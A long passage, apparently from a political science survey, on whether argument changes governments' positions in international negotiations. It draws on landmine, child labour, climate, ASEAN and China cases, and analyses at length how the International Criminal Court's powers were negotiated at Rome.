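Ulbert and colleagues conclude that whether private or public talks are the better setting depends on other conditions. They think private talks work best when governments have fixed and conflicting aims but would all prefer some agreement to none. Such talks mostly happen late, after the full conference has stalled. They let negotiators with strict instructions explain the reasons behind those instructions.

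On their account, public argument works when the speaker needs the audience's consent and doesn't know what the audience thinks. Their model is a courtroom, where a lawyer can't win over the jurors by insulting the other side because they are still undecided. But if a politician on television already knows what his supporters want to hear, he will say it, and the debate becomes a contest to rally supporters.

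This advice is useful because an organiser can often check the conditions in advance. If the neighbour's parliament has to approve any ban on mines and most of its voters have never thought about the subject, the government will need reasons that could convince someone new to it, so a public debate is worth having. If the border towns have trusted their minefields for forty years, ministers will say in public what those towns want to hear, so delegates should begin in private.

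The advice is largely untested, since Ulbert and colleagues worked out these conditions from the same few cases that had given them mixed results. An audience may also be undecided because it isn't interested. Unlike jurors, voters don't have to sit through the evidence, and Chaiken's experiments suggest that people who don't care much about a question judge a claim by who is making it. A government could then win its voters' consent by having a popular general endorse its position, without offering any argument.

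### The people who were not in the room

A delegate who changes her mind in a closed meeting still has to persuade people at home, without the foreign expert who convinced her. Some of her colleagues will wonder whether she has spent so long abroad that she has lost sight of her own country's interests.

The idea adapts Robert Putnam's "two-level game", in which a negotiator can agree only to terms that both the foreign government and her own constituents will accept. Ulbert and colleagues point out that argument can change what those constituents will accept. Campaigners on landmines, climate change and the criminal court persuaded domestic audiences first in order to shift their governments' positions abroad.

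Negotiators can also use domestic opposition as leverage. During the talks on child labour, an American delegate told observers that the United States was pressing other delegations to accept its wording on child soldiers because the Senate might otherwise reject the whole convention. That may have been true, but the senators weren't there, so nobody at the conference could try to change their minds, even though their expected views helped to shape the American demands. Ulbert and colleagues say the American government also used domestic opposition as a bargaining resource in the climate talks.

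They suspect that two-level arguing needs a democracy whose public is open to persuasion. In Ukraine, a few officials decided the policy, so hardly anyone outside the government had to be convinced.

Private talks may also exclude other governments. The World Trade Organization encourages states to settle disputes in private consultations, and *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that this lets them strike deals at the expense of other members. Agranov and Tergiman found a similar problem in the bargaining experiments they report in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*. People competing for a share used private channels to seek favours from whoever had power. When the researchers made all communication public, people competed less and the shares were more equal. A state excluded from private talks may therefore have good reason to distrust the resulting agreement, even if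 everyone who took part was honestly convinced.

Officials who were persuaded also leave their posts. Suppose a working party convinces eight officials, and a quarter of such posts change hands every year. After four years, only two or three of the eight will remain. Their successors will find the policy in the files, perhaps with a summary of the reasons, but they won't have had their own objections answered. An election can remove people faster, as happened to some of the American seabed negotiators in 1981. Public argument has an advantage because it leaves a record of the reasons that a successor can read and an opposition party can quote.

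### Do officials change when they work abroad?

If insulated discussion changes minds, it should do so in Brussels, where officials from every EU member state spend years working together and hear far more of each other's arguments than delegates at a two-week conference do. Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, introduces a set of studies on this question and distinguishes three ways in which an institution might change its members. They may calculate that going along benefits them, they may learn to play the role that colleagues expect of them, or they may become convinced, which is the only one of the three that counts as persuasion.

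Liesbet Hooghe studied senior officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Jan Beyers studied national officials in the Council's working groups, and Jeffrey Lewis studied the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU. Checkel, who brought several of these researchers together in a joint project, reports that they start from the fact that officials belong to several organisations at once. A Belgian in a working group, for example, may still belong to a ministry in Brussels or a political party in Antwerp, and features of the working group or the organisation at home can help or hinder a change of view. According to Checkel, the researchers clearly agree that explaining persuasion inside the EU requires first accounting for the attachments officials bring with them.

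For example, suppose that 70 per cent of officials with ten years in Brussels favour giving the EU more power, compared with 40 per cent of their colleagues at home. The gap could mean that three in every ten officials changed their minds in Brussels. It could also appear without anyone changing their mind, if enthusiasts are more likely to apply for the posting and sceptics more likely to ask for a transfer. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to know what the officials thought before they left home, or at least compare people with similar national careers who had spent different lengths of time abroad.

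Long service seems to affect how officials deal with each other. Kaniok (2021) studied communication in the Council's working groups and found signs that socialisation shaped how delegates talked. The power of their member states and the type of document under discussion also mattered. However, a delegate may pick up the group's manner of speaking within a few months and still want exactly what his ministry wants.

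## Whose arguments do governments accept?

Officials who spend years together in Brussels learn whom to trust. A minister who receives a foreign study of landmines knows less about the people who produced it. She probably can't check their figures herself, so she has to decide whether to believe them. Ulbert and colleagues found strong support for the idea that credible speakers persuade, but a speaker can be credible for several reasons, some of which are hard to combine.

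### What makes a speaker credible

Expertise is the most obvious reason governments accept a speaker's arguments, but in the negotiations that Ulbert and colleagues studied, speakers had to show that they had acquired their knowledge in a way that others accepted as valid. Some started with an advantage because governments had given them the job of supplying information, as with the permanent staff of the International Labour Organization (ILO), known as the Office. The International Committee of the Red Cross had no such role in the landmine talks and had to persuade governments to listen, although it could point to more than a century of work in wars.

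Neutrality is harder to define, since even the Red Cross wanted governments to ban mines. Ulbert and colleagues count a speaker as credible if she is impartial or serves a cause that her listeners consider legitimate, and as less credible if she has something to gain. They think this is one reason diplomats from small states often preside over large conferences.

Negotiators can also hide which country is behind a proposal. Alongside the ASEAN Regional Forum, the Asia-Pacific security dialogue, officials and scholars met unofficially in a personal capacity. Johnston's 2003 chapter explains that a proposal's sponsor sometimes caused more controversy than its content. A proposal adopted first at an unofficial meeting reached ministers without a country's name attached. Chinese officials openly called the unofficial status a fiction but went along with it.

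People also believe members of their own group more readily than outsiders. *Beyond Framing* argues that scholars of international relations mention the speaker's identity but have no theory of it, and proposes the concept of "identity resonance" to supply one. Group membership can conflict with neutrality. For example, a government may see an ally's general as one of its own, even though the general has an interest in what it decides.

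Of the possible reasons diplomats accept someone's argument, liking that person has the least evidence. Johnston reports that Chinese delegates to the Forum were at first unused to informal debate but became more relaxed and flexible over time. They were also learning about the subject during that time, so it is impossible to say how much of the change came from getting to know the other delegates.

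The last quality is consistency. In the climate talks, other delegations used certain principles to test whether the Americans meant what they said. Ulbert and colleagues think the United States lost much of its credibility in the talks on the International Criminal Court because it was inconsistent. People also eventually stop listening to a speaker who keeps changing the norm she appeals to. The need for consistency is a problem for persuasion, because a delegate who has honestly changed her mind will contradict what she said before.

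### Landmines and child labour

Armies had long defended anti-personnel mines as militarily useful. As long as governments believed them, a ban meant giving up some security to protect civilians. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study that challenged this belief. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, wrote it, and officers from several countries endorsed his conclusions. According to Ulbert and colleagues, the study showed that the military value of mines was rather modest and that the damage they did to the development of many societies was much greater.

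Blagden's rank probably helped. A general can easily dismiss a charity worker's opinion about defending a border, but he has to take another soldier's more seriously. Checkel recommends a speaker from the listener's own group, and Ulbert and colleagues recommend a neutral one. The mine study met both recommendations, since a soldier wrote it and a humanitarian body published it.

A different obstacle had prevented progress in the ILO for years. Its members had traditionally treated child labour as a development problem, a result of poverty that poor countries could hardly be expected to solve until they were richer. According to Ulbert and colleagues, describing child labour purely as a violation of individual human rights would not have worked either, because the ILO deals mainly with social rights.

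The ILO Office instead argued that child labour also prolongs poverty. A child who works instead of going to school will probably earn less as an adult, and may then need his own children's wages. If so, a poor country that waits until it is rich to act against child labour will take longer to become rich. Governments adopted a convention against the worst forms of child labour in 1999.

In both cases the advocates combined a new claim about cause and effect with a new frame, and neither would probably have been enough alone. If the Red Cross had only described mines as a humanitarian disaster, a defence minister could have agreed that they were terrible and said that his soldiers would die without them. Evidence that mines were not very useful might have led his army to buy fewer of them, but would have given it no particular reason to want a treaty. By making both claims, the Red Cross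 could argue that mines did great harm for little benefit.

*Stephen Krasner* (Keohane 2010), an essay on the political scientist, describes an experiment that helps to explain what a frame adds. Participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy vital organs. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants were more likely to find it if they had first read about a general who captured a fortress by dividing his army among several narrow roads. The story contained no medical information but helped people use what they already knew. It would not have helped if weak rays had been as harmful as strong ones.

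The child labour argument also did not require governments to adopt a new goal, because the Office appealed to their existing wish for development. Keohane calls this an appeal to "interest, rightly understood", and distinguishes it from framing and from appeals to principle or identity. But the Office's argument was also partly a reframing, which suggests that these categories overlap in practice.

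The landmine case calls for some caution, because Ulbert and colleagues use it as an example of argument changing preferences but elsewhere in the same paper say that campaigners at home pushed governments into agreeing. Both could be true, perhaps of different governments or of different ministries in the same government. The study presumably made it easier for a minister under pressure to give way, because he could tell his generals that he wasn't sacrificing much.

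### Experts inside the government

Political scientists often explain the influence of scientists through epistemic communities, a concept developed mainly by Peter Haas. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect, agree on what counts as evidence, and want similar policies. Haas's best-known case is the Mediterranean Action Plan, which coastal governments adopted in 1975 to reduce pollution. Israel and several of its Arab opponents took part despite agreeing on little else.

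Algeria was suspicious at first because it feared that pollution controls would hold back its industry. Haas argued in a 1989 article that the plan gave money, equipment and standing to marine scientists and ecologists around the Mediterranean. Some of them gained influence in their own governments, which then adopted stronger controls. He found that governments went further where these experts had better access to decision-makers, and that Algeria eventually supported the plan.

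This is a rather indirect kind of persuasion. Many of the scientists already believed in pollution control, so the change was partly in who advised the government and drafted its rules. Ministers may have found the scientists' reasons convincing, or they may have left a technical subject to the people who understood it. Keohane adds that epistemic communities can encourage their members to conform to the group's views. If so, agreement among fifty experts may be weaker evidence than it appears, because they did not reach it independently.

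The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, is an epistemic community with an official mandate. Ulbert and colleagues say this status made its claims persuasive "almost by definition", but only within clear political limits. Delegations with opposing interests can all cite the panel because it sides with none of them. If it said India should cut its emissions by less than Germany, Germany might start treating it as an opponent and question its estimates of warming too.

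The panel can tell governments what will happen if they burn a given amount of coal, but it risks losing its authority if it tells them who should stop. Its neutrality made it credible on the science but limited its influence on fairness, the question that had held up the climate talks.

### What changed in Beijing

The most detailed research on how foreign colleagues influence officials concerns China. *Social States* (Johnston 2007) examines Chinese arms control diplomacy between 1980 and 2000. China was a hard case because its leaders believed that states must rely on their own strength. It was also a novice that joined international institutions quickly after long isolation. Johnston distinguishes three ways the institutions affected China: mimicking, social influence and persuasion.

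According to Ambrosetti's (2010) review of *Social States*, after China entered the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, in 1980, its diplomats began by mimicking how other delegations worked, including their habit of making technical arguments instead of speeches. The foreign ministry built up a small group of specialists, who gradually took the lead in coordinating policy because the talks were too fast and complicated for anyone else to follow. This mattered even if the specialists hadn't changed their minds about disarmament, because China now had officials whose careers depended on taking part.

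Johnston attributes two later decisions to concern for status. In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and accepted tighter rules on the manufacture of anti-personnel mines. Both decisions hurt the Chinese army, which wanted to complete its nuclear programme and made money from selling mines. Chinese diplomats looked for compromises that would avoid condemnation and protect the country's image as a responsible great power. Criticism of China's nuclear tests from non-Western states seems to have been especially uncomfortable. That fits the idea that governments listen to their own group, but the group affected what China was willing to be seen doing, not necessarily what it believed.

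Chinese participants could give reasons other than status for signing the test ban. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* says that China wanted to "meet the trend of the modern world", which sounds like concern for status. But it also says that China needed a peaceful environment for economic growth and already had an effective nuclear force for self-defence. If that is right, China gave up less by signing than Johnston's explanation assumes.

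Johnston also considers cases where criticism failed to move China, which refused to join the 1997 Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines and resisted pressure over human rights. Ambrosetti suggests that the Ottawa campaign weakened itself by leaving the usual intergovernmental channels and letting activists press its moral demands loudly from outside. He is not fully convinced by Johnston's sharp distinction between reputation and material power, because a good reputation can help officials obtain resources, and powerful states may help to organise the disapproval that others seem to express freely.

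Johnston thinks persuasion itself occurred in the ASEAN Regional Forum. Before China joined in 1994, its analysts called multilateral security talks "largely irrelevant" and expected the United States or Japan to dominate them. In late 1996 a Chinese participant used the term "common security", the idea that a country can't make itself safe by making its neighbours feel threatened. By November 1997 an official Chinese paper described security as "win-win" rather than zero-sum. In December 1998 a report commissioned by the foreign ministry said that China's behaviour was one reason other countries feared it.

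China's conduct changed too. In 1994 it objected to working groups meeting between the Forum's annual sessions, but by 1997 it was co-chairing one. It also let ministers discuss the South China Sea, which it had previously insisted on handling with one country at a time.

Johnston's evidence suggests that Chinese officials did not talk about mutual security merely to weaken America's alliances in Asia. If they had, the officials who spoke most warmly of it should have been the most hostile to those alliances. Instead, the keenest were diplomats who accepted that the American alliance with Japan was a reality and might restrain Japan. The alliance's strongest critics were in the army, where he thinks enthusiasm for mutual security was weakest.

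Johnston's most striking evidence comes from a senior Canadian official, who said Chinese delegates did not tell Beijing when others suggested Europe's security conference as a model for the Forum. That conference dealt with human rights as well as weapons, so mentioning it could have turned Beijing against the Forum. Other Canadian diplomats said the Chinese sometimes helped them word proposals so that Beijing would accept them. Johnston later came to expect this kind of strategic behaviour from true believers.

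Keohane isn't convinced that China was persuaded. Johnston claims that Chinese reformers had absorbed capitalist ideas, but Keohane replies that self-interest in trade, investment and good relations with neighbours would explain both China's interest in international institutions and its leaders' statements about them.

That objection works well against the public statements but less well against the diplomats' secrecy, since a government that is only pretending to cooperate doesn't need its diplomats to deceive it. But the diplomats may have been protecting their jobs. The foreign ministry department responsible for the Forum gained a separate division for it in January 1998, and Johnston notes that the department had acquired an interest in the work. His evidence for the secrecy also consists mainly of anecdotes from foreign diplomats.

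Even on Johnston's account, the change was confined to a few people. The foreign ministry unit in charge of the Forum had perhaps eight or ten officers. At a 1997 meeting in Beijing, with many army observers in the room, the diplomats defended a proposal they had earlier suggested they might drop. Johnston also says concern for China's image in Southeast Asia played a critical part in its softer line on the South China Sea.

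Acharya also concludes that China, along with India and Vietnam, internalised norms such as cooperative security through Asian institutions. Later events suggest China did not internalise them very deeply, at least on territory. In 1995 it told the Forum that it would settle disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 2016 it rejected the ruling of a tribunal set up under that convention, which had found against many of its claims. The Asan Forum's *ASEAN-led Multilateralism and Regional Order* argues that drawing great powers into regional institutions may be outdated because it can't produce the understandings those powers need to reach with each other. The officials Johnston studied may have been sincere in 1998 but lost the argument at home or retired.

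### Persuaded, or taking someone's word for it?

Suppose two ministers come to support a ban after the Red Cross publishes its mine study. The first reads the study, asks her generals about its weak points and decides that it is right. The second agrees because the Red Cross published it. The first has clearly been persuaded. It is less clear whether that word fits the second, who accepted the conclusion without considering the reasons for it.

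According to Keohane, an institution has legitimate authority when people believe that it has a "content-independent" right to rule, so that they obey a decision because of who made it. People can also accept a factual claim because of who made it. If the second minister would have believed the Red Cross even if it had reported that mines were highly effective, she was deferring to the Red Cross, and the arguments in the study had no effect on her.

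But deference can be sensible. A minister can't check everything, and if she knows that the Red Cross has been careful and honest in the past, she has good reason to believe its findings. She would also have good reason to stop if she learned it had invented its figures. Her trust responds to evidence about the source, even though she hasn't examined the evidence about mines. An official who tells her "the Red Cross has studied this, and it has no reason to mislead you" is giving her an argument she can dispute.

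The minister might instead agree because respectable governments listen to the Red Cross and she wants hers to be one of them. Chu (2025) argues in *Social Cues* that international institutions make foreign policies seem legitimate in much this way. Their approval signals what the group expects and relieves worries about status, image and belonging. A minister who responds to such a signal may learn nothing about whether mines are useful. Her agreement is acculturation, even if she later says that the experts convinced her.

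It seems reasonable to count a minister's change of mind as persuasion when she has reasons to think the source reliable on that subject, but not when she only wants its approval. The two cases look the same from outside, but an interviewer could ask what would make her stop trusting the source. If she mentions a faulty method or a hidden payment, she is judging its reliability, but she probably isn't if the only thing she can imagine is her allies turning against it.

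The distinction between weighing arguments and trusting a source still matters in practice. The second minister will struggle to answer her own generals when they object that the study ignored narrow mountain passes, because she doesn't know what the study says about passes.

### Do powerful states choose the experts?

Speakers may gain authority because powerful states already like what they say. Governments gave the ILO Office and the climate panel their roles, and they can refuse to invite experts whose findings they expect to dislike. Ulbert and colleagues report that experts without an official role had to ally with like-minded states to have any influence. Keohane similarly says that international campaigns work best when they have sympathisers at high levels of government. A powerful sympathiser can back the argument with trade and aid sanctions, and then it is no longer clear that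 the argument caused any change in another state's position.

The landmine ban is hard to explain this way. The United States, Russia and China declined to join it, yet 122 governments signed in December 1997. The Red Cross can't have owed its credibility with the signatories to the approval of the three strongest military powers. It did need help from medium-sized states such as Canada, which organised the negotiations, and its study evidently did not convince those three powers. American power did not make the United States credible in the talks on the criminal court either.

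Power therefore seems to influence who gets to speak more than who is believed. But choosing the speakers can be enough to decide the result. A government that consults only experts who share its views will always appear to follow expert advice, even though no expert has ever changed its mind. Cases in which a body tells its sponsors something they did not want to hear are more informative. The ILO Office came close to this when it took away poor countries' excuse for waiting, though richer members may have been glad. Listeners can apply the same test to a single witness, which is probably why a brigadier who doubted the value of mines helped the Red Cross more than another campaigner would have.

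## Did argument give the International Criminal Court its powers?

The landmine and child labour talks each relied heavily on one body that governments trusted. The talks on the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, met many of the supposed conditions for persuasion at once. The institution was new, experienced prosecutors spoke for it, specialists met in small groups, and its advocates could appeal to laws of war that governments had already accepted. *The Discursive Process of Legalization* (Deitelhoff, 2009) is the fullest test of how such conditions work together.

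Deitelhoff asks why states created a court that takes a good deal of sovereignty from its members in return for uncertain benefits. Major powers, above all the United States, opposed the plans for it, yet in July 1998 governments meeting in Rome adopted its founding treaty by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. She argues that persuasion during the negotiations changed what states took their interests to be.

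### The draft of 1994

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the first draft of the court's statute in 1994. The draft proposed a court that governments could control. Only a state or the UN Security Council could bring a case, not the prosecutor. The court needed the Council's permission to prosecute anyone over a conflict that the Council was dealing with as a threat to peace, so any of the five permanent members could block a trial with a veto. A state that joined the court had to accept its authority over genocide but could choose which other crimes to accept it for.

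Some governments wanted a much stronger court. In 1995 ten or fifteen diplomats from countries such as Argentina, Canada, Norway and the Netherlands, many of them friends, formed what became known as the Like-Minded Group. By December 1997 the group had agreed on a few basic demands, including a prosecutor who could open cases on her own initiative. It also wanted automatic jurisdiction, meaning that any state that joined would accept the court's authority over all the main crimes. The group worked closely with a coalition of campaign organisations, which had more than 800 members by the time of the Rome conference.

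The Security Council's five permanent members preferred something close to the draft. India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan and Mexico also opposed an independent prosecutor in 1997, though India and Mexico disliked the Council's role as well.

The United States had been the most important supporter of the tribunal that the Security Council set up for the former Yugoslavia, and it wanted a permanent court of the same kind. According to Salon (2001), the Pentagon and Senate Republicans led by Jesse Helms insisted that the country never join a court that might claim jurisdiction over American soldiers or officials. A court under the Council's control would have met that demand, because the United States could have vetoed any such case. Other delegations replied that justice would hardly be universal if great powers could exempt themselves.

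### New frames and new meetings

Deitelhoff argues that weaker states can make persuasion more likely by changing the norms that frame a negotiation and the institutions in which it takes place.

To follow the frames, she coded the reasons delegations gave. Appeals to "political reality", broadly the view that a court has to fit the existing distribution of power, fell from 57 per cent in 1995 to 28 per cent in 1998. Appeals to the public interest rose from 31 per cent in 1997 to 47 per cent in 1998. Ulbert and colleagues looked for this kind of change in reasons as one sign of persuasion.

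These figures could still arise without anybody changing their reasons. Suppose that delegates made 100 speeches in 1995, 57 of them about political reality, and 300 in 1998. If the original delegations gave the same 100 speeches again and only 27 of the 200 new speeches used that frame, the share would fall to 28 per cent. One person did all the coding, so there is no way to check whether somebody else would have sorted the speeches the same way. Hanrieder's objection to research on arguing could also be raised against the labels. An American delegate who said that a court without great-power support would fail its victims was talking about political reality, but he could fairly have said that he was also talking about the public interest.

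The advocates changed the setting by holding meetings outside the UN. Deitelhoff emphasises the regional conferences in Pretoria, Dakar and Budapest, which began in 1997. Governments and campaigners jointly organised several of these conferences, which reached states that had played little part in the New York talks. Fourteen southern African states, led by South Africa, adopted common positions that went further than those of the Like-Minded Group.

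Between the official sessions, government delegates and campaigners met as experts at smaller gatherings in Siracusa, Sicily. A Dutch diplomat recalled that they made progress there. The gatherings were close to the private, insulated setting that Checkel recommends. But the organisers mostly invited delegates who already favoured a strong court, so the meetings probably did more to improve the advocates' proposals than to persuade their opponents.

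Deitelhoff credits persuasion with only part of the outcome and attributes the first turning point in the negotiations to shaming. Many delegations had openly opposed a court in 1995, but at the preparatory meetings of the following years none would say they opposed it. That resembles the rhetorical entrapment of the EU's brakemen more than a change of mind.

### The arguments about the prosecutor

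The debate over the prosecutor looks more like real arguing, because the advocates changed their proposal to meet objections. Opponents feared that a prosecutor with a political agenda would pursue whomever she liked. Argentina suggested in 1997 that she should need approval from a panel of judges before starting an investigation, and formally proposed this with Germany in April 1998. A government that still objected then had to explain why it distrusted the judges as well.

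Louise Arbour, the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, addressed the delegates in December 1997 and seems to have impressed them deeply. She and her predecessor, Richard Goldstone, had authority on the subject, and they argued from their own experience that an international prosecutor was more likely to have too little power than too much.

The American delegation had earlier warned of a maverick prosecutor, but at Rome it published a paper describing one overwhelmed by complaints. Goldstone arrived the next day to argue for an independent prosecutor, and a day later an American human rights organisation issued a 28-page rebuttal. The United States changed its reasons but not its position, which suggests that its delegates were answering arguments that had not convinced them.

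Singapore's chief delegate, Lionel Yee, proposed that the court could go ahead with a case unless the Security Council voted to stop it. Delegates later agreed that the Council could stop a case for only twelve months at a time. Under the 1994 draft, a single veto would have blocked a case, but under Yee's rule it would let the case continue by defeating the vote to stop it. The proposal addressed the permanent members' public objection that a prosecutor might upset delicate peace talks. If any of them also wanted to protect its own officials, it could not easily say so. The United States accepted the idea at Rome.

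### Counting the supporters

Deitelhoff also coded governments' positions on the disputed powers. The figures below are approximate numbers of states, converted from her percentages.

| Question | Early in the talks | At the end | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prosecutor | 4 of 25 (16%) | 69 of 86 (80%) | About 15 both times |
| Automatic jurisdiction | 6 of 21 (28%) | 40 of 55 (73%) | About 14 both times |
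| Security Council approval | 25 of 46 (54%) | 36 of 76 (47%) | – |

Most of the new support for the prosecutor came from states that had not taken a position before, so the rise in the percentage of supporters does not show that most governments changed their minds. Support grew by 65 states, while the number of states taking part in the debate grew by 61 and the number of opponents hardly changed. Only 25 states spoke early on, so at least 44 of the final 69 supporters were new to the debate. If the same 15 states were opposed throughout, at most six of the early speakers came to support the prosecutor later, and at least 59 of the new supporters were newcomers. On jurisdiction, support and participation both grew by 34.

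Persuasion could still explain much of this. A government that said nothing in 1995 may have had no view, then formed one after hearing the arguments. Ukraine's officials in the early 1990s would have counted as newcomers in a table like this. But a government may also have had a view all along and lacked the staff to attend, or joined a group of states and adopted the group's position without much thought.

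Some of the growth must come from higher attendance, because far more states sent delegations to Rome than to the early committees. Some could take part only because campaigners helped them. The Italian organisation No Peace Without Justice supplied legal experts to Bosnia, Sierra Leone, Senegal, Burundi and others, and Samoa and the Solomon Islands engaged foreign law professors. These advisers had their own opinions, so a small state's delegation may have spoken for an independent prosecutor because good arguments had persuaded its government, or because the lawyer advising it already favoured one. Haas's marine scientists influenced their governments in much the same way.

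There is also a good case for coalition building as the explanation. The Like-Minded Group had 62 members by the time of the Rome conference, not far short of the 69 states that Deitelhoff counts as supporting an independent prosecutor. The group was easy to join because it asked its members to agree on very little. Its members also chaired eleven of the fifteen working groups at Rome. Support shifted a great deal on the two questions where the group had a definite demand. It hardly shifted on the question of the Security Council's approval, where the group's common position was vague and called only for a "constructive relationship" that preserved the court's independence.

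That pattern is consistent with persuasion, since governments may have joined the group because its case convinced them. The Council question had also changed by 1998, when Yee's compromise offered a position between full control and none. Still, coalition building explains the difference between the rows without further assumptions, while anyone who credits persuasion has to explain why the arguments worked on two questions and failed on the third.

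By the campaigners' own tallies, 54 states spoke in favour and at least 24 against when delegates first debated the prosecutor at Rome, on 22 and 23 June. The coalition's last count, in July, had 63 in favour and 13 against. The opposition seems to have grown as more states arrived and then shrunk during the conference. Comparing only the beginning and the end would miss this. Some of the 24 may have changed their position, but others may have stopped speaking, and the last count included states that wanted further safeguards.

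The tallies may themselves have changed some positions. Campaigners published them overnight, and delegates faxed them to their capitals. A delegate who wanted an independent prosecutor but thought it politically impossible could see that most of the conference agreed with her. That information could have changed her strategy without changing which court she preferred. An opponent who saw that he was nearly alone might have given way out of discomfort, which is acculturation.

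A list of each state's position at each stage would settle much of this, because it would separate the governments that changed position from those that joined late. Researchers would still need to find out why governments changed position, and Deitelhoff conducted only twelve interviews for a debate that involved 86 states.

### The governments that switched

A few states are recorded as changing position on an independent prosecutor. Mexico opposed one in August 1997 but supported one at Rome. Brazil and Venezuela also moved in favour at Rome, while Kenya moved against. So although the number of opponents stayed at about 15, they may not all have been the same states.

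Britain and France were the most important states to change position. In August 1997 all five permanent members of the Security Council still opposed an independent prosecutor. Britain shifted first, in December, when its delegates said they were listening closely to the case for one. But Britain had elected a Labour government in May, and it joined the Like-Minded Group after the election. Different people were making the decision, so the change is poor evidence of persuasion.

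France's government had also changed in 1997, but its delegation went on resisting. That August it proposed that the court should need the consent of four states before it could try anyone: the one where the crime took place, the one holding the suspect, and the home states of the suspect and the victim. At the opening of the Rome conference, Foreign Minister Hubert Védrine, a former adviser to Mitterrand, supported a prosecutor whose cases judges would review, and called the idea an innovative solution. The concession that won France's support for the court came weeks later, so it can't be the whole reason Védrine changed his position on the prosecutor. It does explain why France accepted automatic jurisdiction, which was the result of a bargain. France had held out for the right to choose whether to accept the court's jurisdiction, and the final treaty let a new member reject the court's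 authority over war crimes for its first seven years.

Later events suggest that Britain and France had not changed their minds about the Security Council. The treaty named aggression as a crime but left the details to a later conference, which met in Kampala in 2010. Both countries had been members of the court for years by then, but they joined the United States, Russia and China in insisting that the court should not try anyone for aggression until the Council had found that aggression had occurred. They had accepted an independent prosecutor for other crimes, but returned to their old preference where the treaty left the question open.

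In the last weeks, the United States mainly bargained. David Scheffer, the head of its delegation, said he would recommend joining if the treaty met American demands on the main issues, and that his government would actively oppose it otherwise. Washington was alarmed by a rule that let the court try a non-member's citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory, because American soldiers abroad could then face trial even if the United States never joined.

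Philippe Kirsch, the Canadian chairman, presented a final package that governments had to accept or reject as a whole. Scheffer spent the last day trying to change it, but a large majority voted not to consider his amendment. *Negotiating for an International Criminal Court* (Bedont and Matas 1998) describes delegates cheering and embracing after the final vote, while Scheffer, who had requested it, sat stone-faced. Because the vote was on the whole package, it does not show how many governments were persuaded that the court should have any particular power. Russia voted for the package but never joined the court.

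### Rival explanations

Rival explanations of the court rely less on persuasion than Deitelhoff's does. *Explaining the International Criminal Court* (Fehl 2004) uses the court as a "practice test" of rationalist and constructivist theories. Rationalists can easily explain why governments wanted a permanent court. Creating a new tribunal for every war was slow and expensive, and British and American officials gave this as their reason for supporting the project. But the weaker court in the 1994 draft would have solved that problem, and the United States would have supported it. Saving time and money does not explain why most governments preferred a more powerful court that the richest potential member would oppose.

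One explanation is that the court's supporters wanted to restrain the United States. In *The Institutionalization of the International Criminal Court*, Huikuri argues that after the Cold War the European Union began to challenge unilateral US policies by promoting new norms and institutions. She calls this strategy "normative binding". Middle powers that can't force a great power to cooperate create a rule, build an institution around it and persuade most other states to join, hoping that the rule will eventually bind the great power too.

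This fits Germany rather well. Germany had been comfortable with a court under the Security Council's authority, but by 1998 it was one of the firmest opponents of that idea. Over the same period, its hopes of a permanent seat on the Council faded. German delegates told French-speaking governments that they should not leave important decisions to the five permanent members. India and Pakistan complained even more strongly about the Council's privileges.

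But resentment of the permanent members can't explain the whole result. India and Pakistan wanted the Council kept out of the court, but they also opposed an independent prosecutor. If they had only wanted to reduce the permanent members' power, a strong prosecutor should have appealed to them. They seem to have worried about what a prosecutor might investigate in their own countries. Huikuri's theory is also better at explaining why middle powers promoted the court than why dozens of small states agreed with them. Some of those small states may have been persuaded, even if the states persuading them had strategic motives. Risse made much the same point about Bush and Gorbachev.

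The theory is at least as useful for understanding what happened after Rome, when the United States pressured other governments over the court. In his review of the book, Kivimäki describes this period as a contest between normative binding, mainly by campaigners and the EU, and American "brute power". The Philippines joined the court, but Indonesia did not.

A state's decision to join the court does not reliably show whether it was persuaded at Rome. *Dependence Networks and the International Criminal Court*, a study of 1998 to 2004 by Goodliffe, Hawkins and two co-authors, found that a state's trading partners, allies and fellow members of international organisations strongly affected whether and when it signed and ratified the treaty. A government that joins because its partners have joined may be protecting its trade or copying its peers. But this explanation works less well for the negotiations,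 where most of the EU's smaller members supported a strong court well before Britain and France did.

### A court without the strongest states

The United States, China and Russia have not joined the court. It had 125 member states in July 2025, according to Rubin (2025) in *The International Criminal Court, Netanyahu, and Berlin's Dilemma*. Rubin described the court's dependence on its members to carry out its arrest warrants as a known weakness.

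The three absent powers can still use the court against others, because the treaty lets the Security Council refer to it a conflict in a country that has not joined. In 2005 the United States abstained, which let the Council refer the war in Darfur, Sudan. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a similar referral of Syria. For crimes in non-member states, the permanent members therefore kept much of the control that the 1994 draft would have given them.

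The rule on territory that the United States opposed at Rome allowed the court to issue warrants for Vladimir Putin in 2023, over crimes in Ukraine, and for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, in 2024, over the war in Gaza. The advocates of a strong court never persuaded Russia or Israel to join, but the legal power they won still covers those states' leaders.

The United States hasn't come to accept the court either. It signed the treaty in 2000, renounced its signature under George W. Bush, and in 2025 imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges. Bower argues that the earlier American campaign for immunity strengthened the court, because American diplomats made their case on legal grounds. Sanctions don't depend on legal argument, and a government that uses them has largely given up arguing.

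Rubin calls the Netanyahu warrant a litmus test for Germany, one of the governments that argued for the court. In 1998 Germany told other states that the great powers should not decide whom the court could try. In February 2025 Friedrich Merz, who was about to become chancellor, said he would find a way for Netanyahu to visit Germany without being arrested.

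## Can rival powers persuade each other about weapons?

The governments that wanted a strong international criminal court created one without the United States, Russia or China. Two enemies that want to limit their weapons need each other's agreement, and each has good reason to distrust the other's advice. A government that calls its rival's new weapon a danger to both countries may be right, but it would probably say the same if the weapon threatened only its own country. Yet the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on missile defence in 1972 and a united Germany in NATO in 1990, and scholars have attributed both decisions to argument.

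### Why a shield could be dangerous

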